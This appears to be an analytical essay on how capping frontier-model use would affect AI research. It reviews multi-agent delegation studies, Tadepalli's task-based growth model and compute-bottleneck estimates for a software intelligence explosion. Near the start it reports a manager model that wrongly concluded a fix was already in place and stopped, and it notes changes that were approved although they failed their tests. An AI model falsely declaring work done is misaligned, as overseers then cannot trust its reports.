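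Liu had seen the same behavior. When the manager could open the project's files itself, it tended to look at one, decide that the fix was already in place, and stop. Versions of the pipeline with file access solved at most one of five development tasks. Without access, the pipeline solved two, or three when the manager could ask for more information. The sample is tiny, but the remedy is simple, since it only requires removing the planner's tools so that it has to ask. *AgentOpt* does not test an equivalent change on HotpotQA. *The Most Expensive Model in Your Agent Pipeline*, a commentary on *AgentOpt*, points out that an instruction forcing the planner to delegate might have fixed the behavior, and that the four benchmarks include no coding or long tasks.

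Two other results from Hua and colleagues bear on which role a laboratory should give its best model. In a mathematics test, one model answered and a second, the critic, could send the answer back up to three times. With Opus answering, the choice of critic changed accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. The best pair scored 98.84%, which left few errors for any critic to catch, so the test doesn't show whether a weak critic would be good enough where errors are common. They also asked a strong model to predict the best combination from descriptions of the models. Its predictions were good where one model does the whole job and ability decides the outcome, but bad on HotpotQA. A laboratory that assigns roles by reputation could make the same mistake, and would have to test the combinations to discover it.

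### Teams against a single strong model

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is a much larger study of when a team of agents does better than one agent alone. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The prompts, tools and computing budget were the same throughout.

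The table gives average success rates from the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). The centralized team is the kind closest to a capped laboratory, since an *orchestrator* hands out subtasks and combines the results. But in these runs the orchestrator and its subagents were the same model.

| Benchmark | One agent | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
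| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a short chain in which each step depends on the last. On that task, the teams made up subtasks to share out, such as having one agent look up a recipe and another check an inventory that all of them could already see.

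Across the benchmarks, the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. If its success rate was above about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve it. This threshold gave the right prediction for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairings tested on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing, not a universal principle, and a team may not help even when a single agent scores below the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent solved only about a third of the tasks, and the centralized teams still did worse.

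Liu's result fits the rule. The strong model solved 60% of its tasks alone, well above the threshold, and delegation left its accuracy roughly unchanged. Delegation did save strong-model tokens, which the study behind the rule does not count separately. That study gives the team and the single agent the same total budget, so messages between agents leave less of it for reasoning. Centralized teams needed an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. A capped laboratory is short only of frontier tokens, so even a team that only matches the single agent may be a large gain.

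A smaller experiment within the study mixed strong and weak models on the web research benchmark. Centralized teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only strong models. For all three companies' models, weak orchestrators with strong subagents did better than strong orchestrators with weak subagents. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents scored 42%, compared with 32% for the all-strong team.

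This is stronger evidence than the HotpotQA result that the scarce model may be better used for execution. A likely reason is that much of the judgment in a web search happens during reading, when the model decides which page to trust, which lead to follow and when to stop. An orchestrator cannot write those decisions into a brief beforehand, and a weak reader may leave the crucial detail out of its report. In Liu's tasks, the difficult part was often finding the cause of a problem, and a manager that knows what the code looks like can explain the cause in a few lines. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Liu did not test a weak manager with a strong worker.

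If AI research were more like the web search, a cap would slow it far more. With the frontier model doing the pipeline's 19 worker hours and a weaker model doing the planning and review, the maximum would drop from 100 experiments an hour to about five.

Teams of equals may not avoid this. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested information sharing and found that OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

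### Anthropic's lead models and subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a commercial product in which a strong model directs weaker ones. The product answers questions by searching the web, so "research" here means looking things up. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone.

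Much of that improvement came from using more tokens. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens explained 80% of the differences in performance. At the time, Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suited to multi-agent systems because fewer of their parts can be done in parallel. The lead agent also had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

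The figures from 2026 are more useful here because they compare setups doing roughly the same amount of work. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, compares a team of a Claude Fable 5 coordinator and Claude Sonnet 5 workers with Fable 5 alone. The job was to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for each of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, and to verify all twenty facts on official pages. The coordinator's only tools were for creating workers and exchanging messages with them. The team was about 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster than Fable 5 alone.

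For a laboratory under a cap, total cost matters less than which model does the reading. Workers read between 84% and 98% of the team's input tokens. Since Fable 5 alone read about as much as the whole team, delegation cut the frontier model's reading by a factor of between about 6 and 50. This reduction depends on how much checking is required. When Fable 5 could decide for itself how much to check, it read one source per fact and cost less than the team.

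On the full BrowseComp benchmark, the same kind of team reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost, according to Anthropic's figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a blog post by a company that sells add-ons for Anthropic's coding tool, gives the accuracies as 86.8% for the team and 90.8% for Fable 5. The team therefore got 13.2% of answers wrong, compared with 9.2% for Fable 5, an increase of more than two fifths. Whether the savings justify the extra errors depends on how serious a wrong answer is and how easily someone can spot it.

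The Decoder also reports on the reverse arrangement, in which Sonnet 5 does the work and asks Fable 5 for advice about once per task. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, this reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost.

Delegation doesn't save money when jobs are small. The full BrowseComp problems each required reading about 31 million tokens. Claude Fast reports that Lance Martin, an Anthropic engineer, tested an easier subset that required 0.37 million and found that a mixed team cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and did no better. Each handoff has a roughly fixed cost because the lead model has to write a brief and read a report. If each was 2,000 tokens, a handoff cost about 14 cents at July prices, so delegating saved money only when a worker had more than about 18,000 tokens to read.

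A capped laboratory should delegate some smaller jobs that a company watching its bills would not, because the worker's part of that handoff doesn't count against the cap. If price is a rough guide to machine time, the frontier model's part takes about as much time as it would need to read 12,000 tokens.

The prices have since moved closer together. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10, and Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2 was due to rise to $3 at the end of August. An input token now costs about 2.7 times as much for the frontier model as for the worker, down from five times. This reduces the saving in dollars but not the saving in frontier tokens.

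### Where checking is cheap

Nearly all of these tests have an answer key or a set of automatic checks, so grading takes no frontier time. Most tasks are also short. Liu's strong model needed about 30,000 tokens for one task, and a frontier instance in the pipeline could write that many in ten minutes.

Liu's pipeline delivered a code change on all 50 tuning tasks. The change passed the tests in 32 cases, crashed the grading software in 2, and ran but did not solve the problem in the other 16. In each of those 16, either the manager had approved the change or the three attempts had run out. This suggests that a laboratory without the tests would have mistaken the approved failures for good results.

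More careful checking would reduce the saving. If checking a result took 15,000 frontier tokens, whichever model produced it, a task would need 45,000 frontier tokens when the strong model worked alone and 21,600 when it managed a worker. The saving per task would fall from 4.5-fold to about twofold. In AI research, where a one-point improvement may be a bug or a coincidence, checking could well use more frontier tokens than any other part of a task.

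Liu's manager may also have benefited from prior familiarity with the code. The tasks come from well-known public projects such as Django, and the manager sometimes made claims about code it had not been shown, apparently from its training. A model that remembers roughly how a project works can plan from short reports, but it would have no such memory of a laboratory's unpublished code or of an experiment nobody has run before.

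Checking the answers also doesn't catch a mistake in the question. In Abrams' comparison, the team and the solo agent both verified all twenty facts on official pages, but both had written the list of parks from memory, and it was wrong. The list included Kings Canyon, which is only twelfth by area, and left out Great Smoky Mountains.

The test closest to AI research is Parameter Golf, an open contest described in OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. Entrants train the best small language model they can in ten minutes on eight powerful chips, and the model and its training code must together fit into 16 megabytes. The score measures how well the model predicts a fixed set of text it did not see in training. Martin tried this with Fable 5 advising and Sonnet 5 doing the work. According to Claude Fast, the pair achieved about 90% of the improvement Fable 5 achieved alone, at about 34%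 of the token cost.

Fable 5's advice at the start did not help, and the ideas it ranked highest tended to work worst. Its advice at checkpoints during the work was useful because Sonnet 5 kept refining small gains without reconsidering its priorities.

This is a secondhand account of one engineer's experiment, but it raises the question of when the pipeline should use its frontier time, half of which is spent before any work starts. If the best model is poor at predicting which ideas will succeed but good at judging from early results which ones to drop, some of that time would be better spent during the experiment. Parameter Golf provides a new score after every ten-minute run. In open-ended research, a result can take weeks and still need interpretation, so a frontier instance would have much less feedback to guide its decisions.

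## Whether many weaker researchers can replace a few stronger ones: Tadepalli's model

A laboratory under a cap can usually add more worker models. How much it gains from them depends on whether enough weaker researchers can do the work of a stronger one. Economic models of research have long assumed they can.

### Counting researchers in one unit

Forecasts of AI progress often start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. In the model, the pace of improvement depends on the amount of research labor and on how advanced the technology already is. Research labor is a single total in which someone twice as productive as a colleague counts as two of that colleague, so greater numbers can always make up for lower skill.

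In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, rejects this assumption for AI research. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If researchers' work could be added up in a single unit, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and finds it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI model could always replace a strong one.

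Cunningham and colleagues still use this assumption in one step of their analysis, where they multiply the computing power used to run AI researchers by a measure of the model's capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. With the exchange rates they cite, one extra point is worth 16% to 35% more computing power, so a ten-point lead is worth between 4.5 and 20 times as much. If that were right, a laboratory whose use of the frontier model was capped would only need more chips, since it could replace the missing frontier instances with a larger number of weaker ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that this always works, and they name a "lack of taste" in AI systems as one reason why research might still have to wait for people.

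### Tasks instead of a total

Tadepalli divides research into a range of tasks, each weighted by the hours it takes. AI can do a share α (alpha) of them, and only humans can do the rest. On a task that AI can do, human and AI work are measured in the same unit and added together, as in the older models. On the other tasks, AI contributes nothing, however many copies are running. A thousand students could therefore replace Radford at cleaning data, but not at the tasks that only Radford can do.

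The structure comes from models of the whole economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews this literature and describes a common finding that the steps hardest to improve keep limiting growth. It also cites a 2026 model in which growth can be explosive despite these bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Tasks in Tadepalli's model are complements, meaning extra work on one is worth less when the others lag behind. Twice as much code is of little use if nobody has time to interpret the results. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can make up for another. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money increases the ratio of AI work to human work by σ%. At σ = 0 the ratio stays the same, because the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions. Tadepalli assumes a value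 between 0 and 1.

AI can then improve in two ways. *Capability* is the share of tasks it can do at all, and *efficiency* is its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. These definitions differ a little from ordinary usage. If a model that can already write code starts writing better code at the same price, that counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

Let L be the number of human researchers and X the total output of the AI systems, measured in human researchers. If the laboratory assigns both as well as possible, its research capacity is

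R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This holds as long as AI supplies at least a share α of the combined labor. When it supplies less, people also do some of the tasks that AI could do, and capacity is L + X.

Two limits follow. Capacity can never exceed L + X, the total supply of labor. Nor can it exceed

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

which is the ceiling it approaches as AI output grows without bound.

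### The ceiling under a cap

In Tadepalli's model, the scarce group is human researchers. Tadepalli does not apply the model to a capped laboratory, but it can be adapted to one by letting L be the frontier instances and X the output of the worker models. The frontier share is then 1−α, the share of tasks that the worker models cannot do. The results compare this laboratory with one in which the same frontier instances do all the work.

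With a frontier share of 20%, the ceiling is 5 times that baseline at σ = 0, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 62 times the baseline.

The gap is so large because the formula combines two gains. When workers take over four fifths of the tasks, the frontier instances can spend five times as long on each remaining task. At σ = 0, this is the only gain. At higher values, plentiful worker output also makes up for some of the missing frontier work, which multiplies the result by another 5^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.61 this second factor is 12.4, so the total gain is 5 × 12.4 = 62 times.

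In a laboratory, σ describes how much extra worker output helps when a frontier instance's time is scarce. Suppose the instance has an hour to decide whether a small improvement is real. Workers could repeat the experiment twenty times and test the method on three other models. If these results make the instance's decision much more valuable, σ is fairly high. If the instance needed only one clean run and the other results add nothing, σ is close to zero. The extra runs might also let the instance decide in half an hour, but Tadepalli's model treats that as a reduction in the frontier share, a separate quantity.

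σ is likely to differ from one kind of research to another. In a search over training settings, workers can try every candidate, which makes up for a poor choice of where to start. When two results contradict each other and someone has to work out what is wrong with the theory, another thousand runs of the same kind may not help at all.

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ, as the table shows.

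| σ | Ceiling at a 20% frontier share | Ceiling at a 5% frontier share | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | Fixed proportions |
| 0.17 | 7 | 37 | Bottom of the range in GATE |
| 0.5 | 25 | 400 | A 2024 growth model |
| 0.61 | 62 | 2,200 | Tadepalli's baseline, from GATE |
| 0.67 | 131 | 8,800 | A 2023 growth model |
| 0.83 | 13,000 | 45 million | Top of the range in GATE |

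Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has measured σ for research tasks. The figure of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the world economy. Like the other growth models in the table, it draws on estimates of how easily machines and buildings replace labor across whole economies. An economy can adjust in many ways that a research team can't. For example, when one service becomes expensive, people can buy something else, but a laboratory that can't interpret its experiments has no obvious alternative. Attempts to measure how well computing power replaces labor in AI research itself have produced contradictory results. The figure of 62 is therefore best treated as an illustration of how much the result depends on σ, and fivefold is the safer number for planning.

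### How many workers it takes

A ceiling of 62 also requires unlimited worker output. The next table uses the full capacity formula, again with a frontier share of 20%, and gives worker output as a multiple of what the frontier instances could produce.

| Worker output | Research at σ = 0 | Research at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 | 5 |
| 10 times | 5 | 9.9 |
| 100 times | 5 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 times | 5 | 52 |
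| Unlimited | 5 | 62 |

σ makes no difference until the workers' output exceeds four times the frontier output, because until then the workers are only doing their own four fifths of the work. Beyond that point, a laboratory with σ = 0 gains nothing from more workers, while one with σ = 0.61 keeps gaining at a falling rate. With σ = 0.61 and 100 frontier instances, a laboratory needs workers with the combined output of 10,000 frontier instances to get just past half of its ceiling. Doubling the workers would then raise research by 22%, while doubling the frontier instances would raise it by 53%. So even with a generous σ, the laboratory has good reason to want a looser cap.

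Progress also speeds up less than in proportion to research effort. Tadepalli's model includes a *parallelization penalty*, the loss that arises because researchers working side by side tend to duplicate one another's work. The pace of progress rises with R^λ, where λ (lambda) is at most 1. *GATE* cites an estimate of about 0.4 for programmers' work on Stockfish, a chess program. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about a third. Multiplying effort by 5 makes progress 1.9 times faster, and multiplying it by 62 makes progress only 5.2 times faster, so the penalty removes much of the difference between the results for the two values of σ.

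Other models assume much larger gains from extra researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam notes that Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam thinks results from large teams of agents suggest that such assumptions are far too high.

### When the worker models improve

Better workers can take over tasks that used to need the frontier model. If the frontier share falls from 20% to 10%, the ceiling doubles to 10 at σ = 0 and rises almost sixfold, to 367, at σ = 0.61.

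The actual gain is smaller when the supply of workers is limited. With worker output at 100 times frontier output and σ = 0.61, cutting the frontier share from 20% to 10% raises research from 32.5 to 68 times the baseline. Cutting it to 5% raises research to 91. Research can't exceed 101 times the baseline, the combined output of both groups, because the same workers have to cover more tasks as the frontier share falls.

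For the same reason, Tadepalli argues that neither capability nor efficiency can substitute for the other. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labor over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI produces more on the tasks it can already do, but the remaining tasks limit overall progress, which economists call a Baumol effect.

According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In Tadepalli's original setting, where humans are the scarce group, a 26% share gives a ceiling of only 1.35 times at σ = 0 and 2.2 times at σ = 0.61. The ceiling rises slowly as workers take over the first tasks and steeply as they take over the last few.

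Unlike human researchers, frontier instances become cheaper to run over time. If the laboratory has capped the number of guarded machines, more efficient software lets those machines do more work, which raises L and lifts the ceiling in proportion. If it has capped the number of instances or the amount of text they process, L doesn't change. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, so after a year a cap on machines could be much looser than a cap on text. Replacing the frontier model with a larger one would use up some of that gain.

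### Whether progress could sustain its own acceleration

Tadepalli built the model to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips and no new staff, a scenario known as a *software intelligence explosion*. Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement takes more research than the last. Tadepalli uses *returns* to mean the number of times AI efficiency, or the ceiling set by human-only tasks, doubles for each doubling of accumulated research effort. The acceleration sustains itself only if both returns exceed one.

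The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, so the returns are 1.33/1.24 = 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli then estimates how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

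To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely the published evidence varies.

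Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and the evidence on it is poor. Tadepalli's figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models, which alone would give returns of 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, would give 0.1. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined would.

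Cunningham and colleagues used a different method and reached a less favorable estimate. They calculate that the acceleration can sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

### What the growth results imply for a cap

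Neither of the two returns depends on the number of researchers in the scarce group. In the adapted model, capping frontier instances therefore slows research at any given level of technology, but it doesn't determine whether progress can sustain its own acceleration.

How long the cap matters depends on whether efficiency or capability has lower returns. If efficiency does, the frontier share shrinks so fast that research ends up depending almost entirely on worker output, and the number of frontier instances hardly matters. If capability does, research effort stays proportional to the number of frontier instances, so halving the cap halves it. Tadepalli's estimates point to the first outcome, even at σ = 0, where the returns to capability drop to about 1.35 but still exceed the returns to efficiency. So σ has little effect on this long-run result, although it strongly affects the ceiling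 at any one moment.

On the baseline trend, a cap would therefore be a temporary problem. If the time horizon of the worker models doubled, a frontier share of 20% would fall to about 8%. At the pace since 2023, which includes the effect of growing computing power, the doubling would take a little over four months.

There are good reasons to doubt that the frontier share would fall so smoothly. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But deciding which of ten experiments to run might take an expert only five minutes and yet require a laboratory's best model. A worker model could learn to write programs that would take a person a week and still be bad at that decision. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and need little outside context, unlike most research decisions. The estimate of how work is spread over long tasks is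 based on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours.

The standard for choosing experiments may also rise. Next year's worker model might choose experiments as well as today's frontier model does, but next year's frontier model may choose them better still. Whether the laboratory can then leave the choice to the workers depends on how much the extra quality is worth. Tadepalli's model can't be used to answer this, because once AI can do a task at all, the model treats doing it brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately with fewer resources. Within each task, the model therefore still makes the assumption it was meant to replace. Tadepalli considers this assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, and notes that the model leaves out any explosion driven by better research taste than the best humans have.

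The model also leaves out experiment compute, so a laboratory with 62 times the research effort needs no more chips to run the extra experiments. Tadepalli considers this one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If experiment compute counts as a research input alongside staff, research inputs have grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year instead of 2.4, and the estimated efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

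## When experiments, not researchers, set the pace

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it by training a model, which takes chips and time however clever the researcher is. The pipeline with 100 frontier instances, like Tadepalli's model, left out any limit on chips. Real laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the rest went to training that did not directly shape a released model.

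If a laboratory runs out of chips for experiments before it reaches the cap on frontier instances, the cap slows its research little or not at all. Whether that happens depends on how far extra or better researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

### A ceiling set by chips

Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, examined this with a standard economic formula. Let K be experiment compute and L research labor, human or AI, each measured relative to today's level. The pace of progress in AI software is then

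Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight of computing power, and ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, this time between labor and computing power, through σ = 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α · L^(1−α), and progress has no upper limit.

A negative ρ does put a ceiling on progress. If computing power stays at K = 1 while labor grows, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the two inputs equal weight, so α = 0.5. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32, which means that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

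The table applies the formula to increases in labor with the chips held fixed.

| Research labor | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

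The first column comes from an estimate for American manufacturing. Epoch AI had used that estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall. Economists' estimates of ρ in other settings range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere between 2 and 100.

### Higher and lower ceilings

Forethought thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than nearly all of these estimates. One reason is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. In the formula, doubling labor alone raises output by 38% at ρ = −0.4, 40% at ρ = −0.2 and 41% at ρ = 0. Real data could not distinguish figures this close, yet the three values of ρ imply ceilings of 6, 32 and infinity.

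Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might find such methods in weeks. They can also test an idea at a hundredth of the scale or stop a hopeless experiment early, options that a washing machine factory doesn't have. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. These are judgments, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers.

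Another argument is that the number of chips is an imperfect measure of how many experiments researchers can run. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can keep growing even if nobody buys another chip.

Skeptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter much, and that better algorithms do not make more of these experiments possible, because the largest runs use those algorithms too. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow over that period, as it should have if such experiments were the bottleneck.

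That is a good reply to the strictest version of the objection, but small experiments sometimes mislead. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One pointed out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on small models would have dropped it. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency in initial training has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm brings no benefit until the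 laboratory has enough training compute to exploit it.

The interviewers also asked the five researchers to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labor. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and they thought progress might go 2 to 20 times faster. In the formula with equal weights, a speedup of 2 corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a speedup of 20 to about −0.07, so their answers cover most of the disputed range.

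### What laboratories' spending reveals

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from how AI companies divide their spending between people and chips. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, it will use more computing power per employee, and the size of the shift shows how well one replaces the other. In symbols,

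ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of computing power. The slope of the line through the data is σ.

Whitfill and Wu estimated a slope of 2.58, meaning that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee. A slope above one means that researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up by adding researchers.

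They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

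Both versions start from the fact that companies have spent a growing share of their money on computing power. A unit of computing power has become far cheaper relative to wages. If units are what matter, companies bought so many more of them that computing's share of spending rose, as happens when buyers can substitute a cheaper input for a more expensive one. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If such experiments are what matter, companies kept paying for them as the price rose because nothing could replace them.

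The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio varied, though not if it was simply a different constant. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments implies a ratio of research to training compute closer to nine to one, although the two figures may define training differently.

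The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and part of the wage data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below one. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would mean a ceiling of a little over 300.

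In the version where labor and computing power are substitutes, a capped laboratory could always have used more frontier instances, so the cap always slows its research. If near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck instead, the laboratory needs only enough researchers to keep those experiments running, and a cap above that number does no harm.

### Later estimates

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, took a position between these two. They estimated that computing power takes up 59% to 75% of what AI companies spend on research. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals its effect on output, so they assumed that 1% more computing power yields about 0.67% more research. In a Cobb–Douglas function, that leaves an exponent of one third for labor. Adding researchers could then raise output without limit, but a thousand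 times as many with the same chips would produce only ten times as much research. The exponent also cuts the estimated returns to research to a third, below the level at which acceleration could sustain itself.

This estimate would also lower Forethought's ceiling. Forethought used equal weights and called α the less important of the two parameters, but if computing power has a weight of two thirds, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

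The question was still open as of September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. They don't choose a formula because they think too little is known about how people and AI systems differ as researchers. The best test they propose is to give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute, which would be expensive. Varying AI labor instead of human labor would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

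Managers' answers could show which input is scarcer today, but neither they nor economists' data can show where the ceiling is, because the effect of doubling an input differs by only a few percentage points across the possible ceilings. A capped laboratory could still learn a lot by asking its managers what difference twice as many frontier instances would make, and then asking the same about experiment chips. If the managers would barely notice the extra instances, the cap is not what slows them down.

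Other recent work differs mainly in how much it leaves out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to keep the calculation simple. Taken literally, this assumption would mean no cap on AI researchers could matter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

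METR (2026) proposes a measure that adds up the costs of tokens, experiment compute and human labor and finds the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. But a run takes only minutes, so labor is probably the main expense, unlike at a leading laboratory.

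### A company with too many chips

Ryan Greenblatt and AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland approached the question with a thought experiment in which three companies each have 10 million chip-years of computing power but very different amounts of labor.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
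| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that hired fast | Like the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

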